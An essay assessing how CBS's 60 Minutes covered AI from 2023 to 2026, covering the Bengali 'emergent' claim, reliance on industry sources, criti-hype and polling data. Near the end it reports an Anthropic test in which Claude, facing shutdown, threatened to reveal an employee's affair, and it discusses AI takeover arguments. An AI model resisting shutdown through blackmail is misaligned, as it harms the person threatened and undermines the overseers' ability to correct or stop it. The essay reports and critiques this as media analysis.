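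Translation scores can behave in a similar way. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, so a translation with many correct words in the wrong order may score close to zero. For the 29 languages with the least text in PaLM's data, the average score into English with five examples was 0.8 at 1 billion parameters, 6.6 at 8 billion and 35.4 at 540 billion. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the improvement was sudden, and the small models were also trained on less text.

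Schaeffer's argument does not explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their next-word prediction reached a certain quality, even with smoother ways of scoring. By 2025, the dispute was partly about what "emergent" should mean. That year Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who is not related to Margaret Mitchell, argued in work with David and John Krakauer that surprising test results are not enough, and that there should also be evidence that a network has developed a new and simpler internal organisation. More test scores cannot settle whether it has. In 2026, people still use "emergent" both for sudden jumps and for skills that were merely unexpected.

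Bender went further in 2023, saying that "emergent properties" was a respectable way of saying AGI. That is unfair to researchers who use the term for something measurable, but it describes fairly well how the phrase sounded on *60 Minutes*.

### What CBS did about it

Melanie Mitchell, one of the programme's sharpest critics, hoped in a tweet quoted by The Daily Beast that a journalist would review the whole segment "as a case study in how not to cover AI". Abeba Birhane, a researcher at Mozilla, called the interview "irresponsible", according to Fox News. The Bengali passage deserves this criticism, but the report as a whole doesn't. The same *60 Minutes* team had exposed Bard's five invented books, and checking Google's published paper in a similar way would have caught the mistake about Bengali.

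CBS told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, but it did not answer BuzzFeed News on the record or reply to Fox News. The online transcript from CBS News includes Pelley's sentence as he spoke it. In an editor's note at the end, CBS says it edited the text to match the video, but does not mention Bengali.

CBS had an easy chance to correct the sentence when it repeated the report on 9 July 2023, twelve weeks after the first broadcast. The CBS News listing promotes the story with the same warning about competition between technology giants but doesn't mention Bengali, so it doesn't show whether CBS kept the sentence.

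### "Sent out onto the internet"

Two years later, CBS News was still giving a misleading picture of how these programs learn. CBS wrote in its article on the Hassabis interview that they "are sent out onto the internet". The phrase is not a quotation from Hassabis.

Google assembled a fixed collection of text to train PaLM. About half was social media conversations, and the rest was web pages, books, computer code, Wikipedia and news. Engineers split the collection into blocks of 2,048 tokens and trained the network on those. Briakou and colleagues could later count the Bengali because Google knew exactly which blocks it had used.

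By 2025, companies had added further stages to this process. Some had models practise tasks, including searching the web, and reinforced the behaviour that led to good results. Engineers still chose the tasks and the rewards.

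## Did the reports warn the public or promote the companies?

The reports both warned the public and promoted the companies. The first was largely a showcase for Google, though Pelley asked its chief executive some hard questions. The Hinton interview was a warning, but it included nobody who disagreed. In 2025, Hassabis described serious dangers between demonstrations of products Google hoped to sell.

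### Who got to speak

Six people from Google gave interviews for the first report. A seventh, whom the CBS News transcript calls only Ryan, repeats Pelley's request for an apple to a robot. Pelley mentions critics in one sentence near the end and doesn't name any. He also says a few Google employees had quit, some because they thought the company was releasing AI too slowly and others because they thought it was going too fast, but none of them appears in the report.

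Such people were easy to find. In December 2020, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Google fired Mitchell two months later. Both women had worked on the paper with Emily Bender, so three well-known critics of this technology had been in the news two years before Pelley's visit. Bender and Mitchell criticised the broadcast on Twitter, presumably to a much smaller audience. Hinton also still worked at Google when the report aired, and his resignation became news two weeks later.

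Hinton was the only person interviewed in the October report. The updated CBS News transcript lists Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as his fellow Turing Award winners but does not include their views. Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had told the BBC in June that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

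LeCun's main argument was that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He thought people have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers have no need to build it into a machine. His argument directly addresses the question Hinton could not answer on air, why machines would want to take over. A good reply to LeCun is that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal, but viewers heard neither the objection nor the reply. Pelley could also have mentioned that LeCun worked for a company that was building AI, and so had his own reasons to be reassuring.

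The disagreement was already public. Fortune (2023) reported in May that the field's pioneers were warning of its dangers but didn't agree on what the dangers were. The same article quotes Hinton telling a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI systems would have read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote", a line he repeated on *60 Minutes* five months later. A profile of one person is respectable journalism, and it doesn't need a rebuttal after every answer. But when the subject predicts something that another winner of the same prize thinks absurd, viewers should at least hear that the other view exists.

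For the 2025 report, the article by CBS News quotes only Hassabis. It contains no outside expert and no critic, named or unnamed.

Reporting on AI often relied heavily on industry. In 2018, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University studied 760 articles in British news outlets. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. The study is old and covers only British outlets, so it can't establish what was normal for American television in 2023. Still, all six of Pelley's interviewees came from industry, a much higher share than the study found.

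### What Google gained

Access journalism is reporting that depends on its subjects letting the reporter in. It doesn't require a corrupt bargain. Pelley could film the soccer robots only if Google let him in, and a company that feels ambushed doesn't have to invite a reporter back. *60 Minutes* returned to DeepMind two years later, but that proves little, since Hassabis had won a Nobel Prize in the meantime and any programme would have wanted to interview him.

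The first visit came during what Fordyce and Murray called a "PR offensive", and it gave Google a nearly ideal setting. Viewers learned that Google's new campus collects more water than it uses, and that Pichai's family in India waited about five years for a telephone. They also heard Hassabis call DeepMind's protein database "a gift to humanity". These details are pleasant and informative, though limited.

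A line of Pelley's own narration helped Google more. He described a debate between people who hope AI will save humanity and people who predict doom, and placed Google in the "optimistic middle" because it was releasing AI gradually to give people time to adjust. This presented a commercial decision as moderation. Many critics would have disagreed with that placement. Some thought Google was rushing out an unreliable product because it was afraid of Microsoft, which is roughly what Pelley had reported a few minutes earlier.

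The 2025 report resembled a product preview in some ways. It aired in the same month as Google's Cloud Next conference, where the company had introduced many AI models and features (VentureBeat, 2025). Project Astra was open only to trusted testers at the time. 9to5Google noticed that Astra's greeting to Pelley relied on a memory of earlier conversations, which Google's public assistant, Gemini Live, did not yet have. The report also showed Astra running on smart glasses. Journalists should look at unreleased technology, especially if it may be dangerous. But Google chose what to show and when, and nobody outside the company could check how well it worked on an ordinary day.

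### Mystery and responsibility

Bender told BuzzFeed News that companies must not "displace that accountability to the so-called AI systems themselves", and that talk of mysterious properties makes it harder to write suitable regulation. If a program teaches itself things and nobody knows how, its mistakes seem to be its own. People then focus on what the machine might do next and less on who chose its training data, tested it and decided to release it, which are the decisions a regulator can do something about.

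Pelley's narration often attributes to the software what could be attributed to the company. He said of the five invented books that "Bard fabricated the titles", but he could equally have said that Google had released a product that recommends books that don't exist. Pichai's closing remarks have a similar problem. When he said that these were "all things society needs to figure out" and "not for a company to decide", he was asking for regulation, which is to his credit. But Google had already decided to release Bard, leaving society to figure these things out afterwards.

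However, Bender's argument depends on mystery excusing a company, and mystery can also count against one. If a product's makers admit that they can't explain its behaviour, a legislator may well conclude that they should not sell it until they can, or at least that somebody else should test it first. Hinton cited the black box as a reason for experiments and government rules. Bender's criticism is right about much of the April report but applies much less well to the October one.

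A broader criticism is that warnings about a technology's dangers also advertise its power. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology and makes them frightening. A 2023 Vice podcast with Vinsel applied the idea to talk of AI killing everyone, and suggested that people say such things "when they're selling something". The Bengali claim is a close example, because the false statement that an AI had picked up a language without training made the product seem both impressive and alarming.

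The charge is much weaker against Hinton. He had left Google, and warning people about an AI takeover was an unlikely way to sell a product. He had invested in Cohere, which makes language models, and on the day his resignation became news he wrote that Google had "acted very responsibly", but neither fact gives him much reason to invent a danger.

The idea of criti-hype also can't show whether a danger is real. When an arms manufacturer boasts that its missile could destroy a city, it is advertising, but the claim may still be true. The idea is a useful reminder to check claims about what a technology can do, and Pelley should have checked the one about Bengali. But it has been a poor guide to AI's progress, because the systems of 2026 can do much of what sounded like salesmanship in 2023.

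### The harms already under way

Vinsel has also complained that critics neglect ordinary harms. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his view that researchers who deplore technology's harms often go on to study whatever new invention is being hyped, before many people use it or it has hurt anyone.

Pelley's reports are open to the same complaint. In the Hinton transcript, one 19-word sentence covers fake news, bias in hiring and policing, and battlefield robots. The passage about Hinton's father and his beetles is several times as long. The Google report spends more time on jobs and disinformation, but discusses them mostly in the future tense. Pichai said it "will be possible" to make a convincing video of Pelley saying something he never said, though people had been making fake videos for years. Neither report includes anyone who had lost a job or suffered from an automated decision.

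Other *60 Minutes* correspondents interviewed such people. In 2021, Anderson Cooper reported on men whom police had wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified them. In November 2024, Lesley Stahl interviewed Kenyans who earned about two dollars an hour labelling data, some of it violent or sexual, for American AI companies. Regular viewers therefore got a broader picture than Pelley's three reports gave.

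Pelley was probably still right to ask about the larger danger, because he had only 13 minutes with Geoffrey Hinton and that danger was why Hinton had left his job.

### The hard questions

Pelley's first question on air to Pichai, the head of a company worth $1.3 trillion, was whether society was prepared for what was coming. Pichai answered partly no, because institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes. Pelley also asked whether Bard was safe, how great a risk disinformation posed, whether Bard made many things up and whether anyone could fix that. Pichai admitted that no one in the field had solved the problem. These were the right questions, and more than seven million people saw him answer them.

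Fordyce and Murray wrote that Pichai was trying to "travel the high road" by talking openly about the technology's shortcomings. Admitting faults was a sensible part of the publicity campaign, because a company that describes its product as an experiment has an excuse ready when the product fails. The admissions told viewers something true, but they are weaker evidence of tough interviewing than they seem.

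The team's check on Bard's five invented books is better evidence. Without it, the scene in which Bard instantly wrote an essay on inflation would have been flattering. Any viewer could repeat the check with a library catalogue. It also taught people that a chatbot's fluent, confident answer could be entirely false, which was one of the most useful things to know about chatbots in 2023. Pelley mentioned Bard's button for checking its answers with an ordinary Google search, but the invented books gave viewers a better reason to use it than anything Google said.

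Hinton's interview was valuable because he spoke plainly. He said that people usually get something wrong the first time they deal with it, and that they must not get AI wrong. He also said he saw no path that guaranteed safety, which an executive could hardly say on television and then go on doing his job.

Some of the praise that followed these broadcasts was for the guests and was not an independent judgment of Pelley's journalism. After the 2025 report, Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI company Perplexity, called Hassabis a genius, according to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025). The University of Toronto, Hinton's own university, gave his interview a respectful write-up.

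### Did the reports change minds?

Americans became more worried about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, regularly asks adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Pew survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 15% |
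| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 10% |

The whole increase in the share of worried people came before the Hinton interview, and the share barely moved after October 2023. Pelley's Google report and its July repeat fell between the first two surveys, but so did the first months of ChatGPT's popularity, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation, the Senate hearing and the statement on extinction.

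Such polls couldn't detect the effect of one programme anyway, even if it changed hundreds of thousands of minds. The Hinton episode drew 9.4 million viewers, less than 4 percent of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States. If it made one viewer in ten more concerned than excited, an unusually large effect, the national figure would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points, which is smaller than Pew's margin of error of more than one point.

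Pew's question also doesn't mention a takeover. People may answer it with jobs, privacy or schoolwork in mind, and a different question can produce a different trend. Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share who said more harm fell from 40 percent in May 2023 to 31 percent a year later, in surveys of more than 5,000 adults each. Hinton's warning aired between the two surveys, but the drop doesn't show that it reassured people.

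Fear of extinction was common before Pelley reported on it. On 3 April 2023, 13 days before the Google report, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Some 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. All these surveys predate the surge of fear that Brumfiel described in September 2026, so they don't measure how people felt after it.

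To measure the effect of a broadcast, researchers would have to question the same people before and after it and compare viewers with similar people who had not watched. An experiment would be better. In a similar experiment published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

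That is some evidence that a report like the Hinton interview can affect opinion, and it counts against the idea that talk of a takeover distracts the public from everything else. But reading headlines isn't much like watching a 13-minute interview, and the experiment measured opinions immediately afterwards. The public can worry about several things at once, but airtime and parliamentary time are limited, so producers and legislators may still be distracted.

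### Later reports on CBS

CBS's later reports help show which of these faults Pelley could have avoided. For the two 2025 reports, the table lists the people quoted in CBS's own articles.

| Report | Who speaks | Critical voices |
|---|---|---|
| Pelley on Google, April 2023 | Six interviewees, all from Google | One sentence about unnamed critics |
| Pelley on Hinton, October 2023 | Hinton | None |
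| Pelley on Hassabis, April 2025 | Hassabis | None |
| Cooper on Anthropic, November 2025 | Four people, all from Anthropic | Unnamed critics' charges, which Amodei answers |
| Pogue on AI risk, September 2026 | Kokotajlo, Hinton, Turner and Ng | Ng |

Anderson Cooper's *60 Minutes* report on Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had much the same structure as Pelley's visit to Google. Everyone quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* works for the company. The most striking scene is a test in which Claude ran the email of a fictional firm. Claude discovered that it was about to be shut down and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. This is far better evidence about loss of control than anything Pelley showed, because it is a specific experiment with a specific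 result. However, Anthropic itself designed the test, ran it, explained it and reported that it had since fixed the problem.

Cooper improved on Pelley by addressing the hype charge openly. The article says that some people in Silicon Valley think Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exaggerates the risks to help his business. Amodei answered the accusation of "safety theater" by saying that people could already verify some of his claims and that others would depend on the future. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that he also wanted more regulation and wanted company leaders such as himself to make fewer of the decisions. Pichai had said much the same about Google two and a half years earlier.

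David Pogue's report for *CBS Sunday Morning* included a sceptic, as the Hinton interview should have. According to CBS News, Pogue spoke to Hinton, to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting very rapid AI progress, and to Alex Turner, who works on AI safety. He then asked Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI program, whether people should take the talk of a threat to humanity seriously. Ng has long been a sceptic, and once compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also invests in AI companies, so he has an interest too. Whether one sceptic out of four is the right number depends on what one thinks of the arguments, but viewers at least learned the name of someone who disagreed.

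Pogue began CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) by saying that AI going rogue had stopped being science fiction that summer. In 2023, Pelley had no such event to report, only a forecast. Forecasts are harder to test, so he had more reason to find a second opinion.

After Pelley's dismissal, *60 Minutes* covered some of the people he had left out. CBS News' *Will AI take your job?* (2026) describes an October report about Americans who teach AI the skills they built over their careers.
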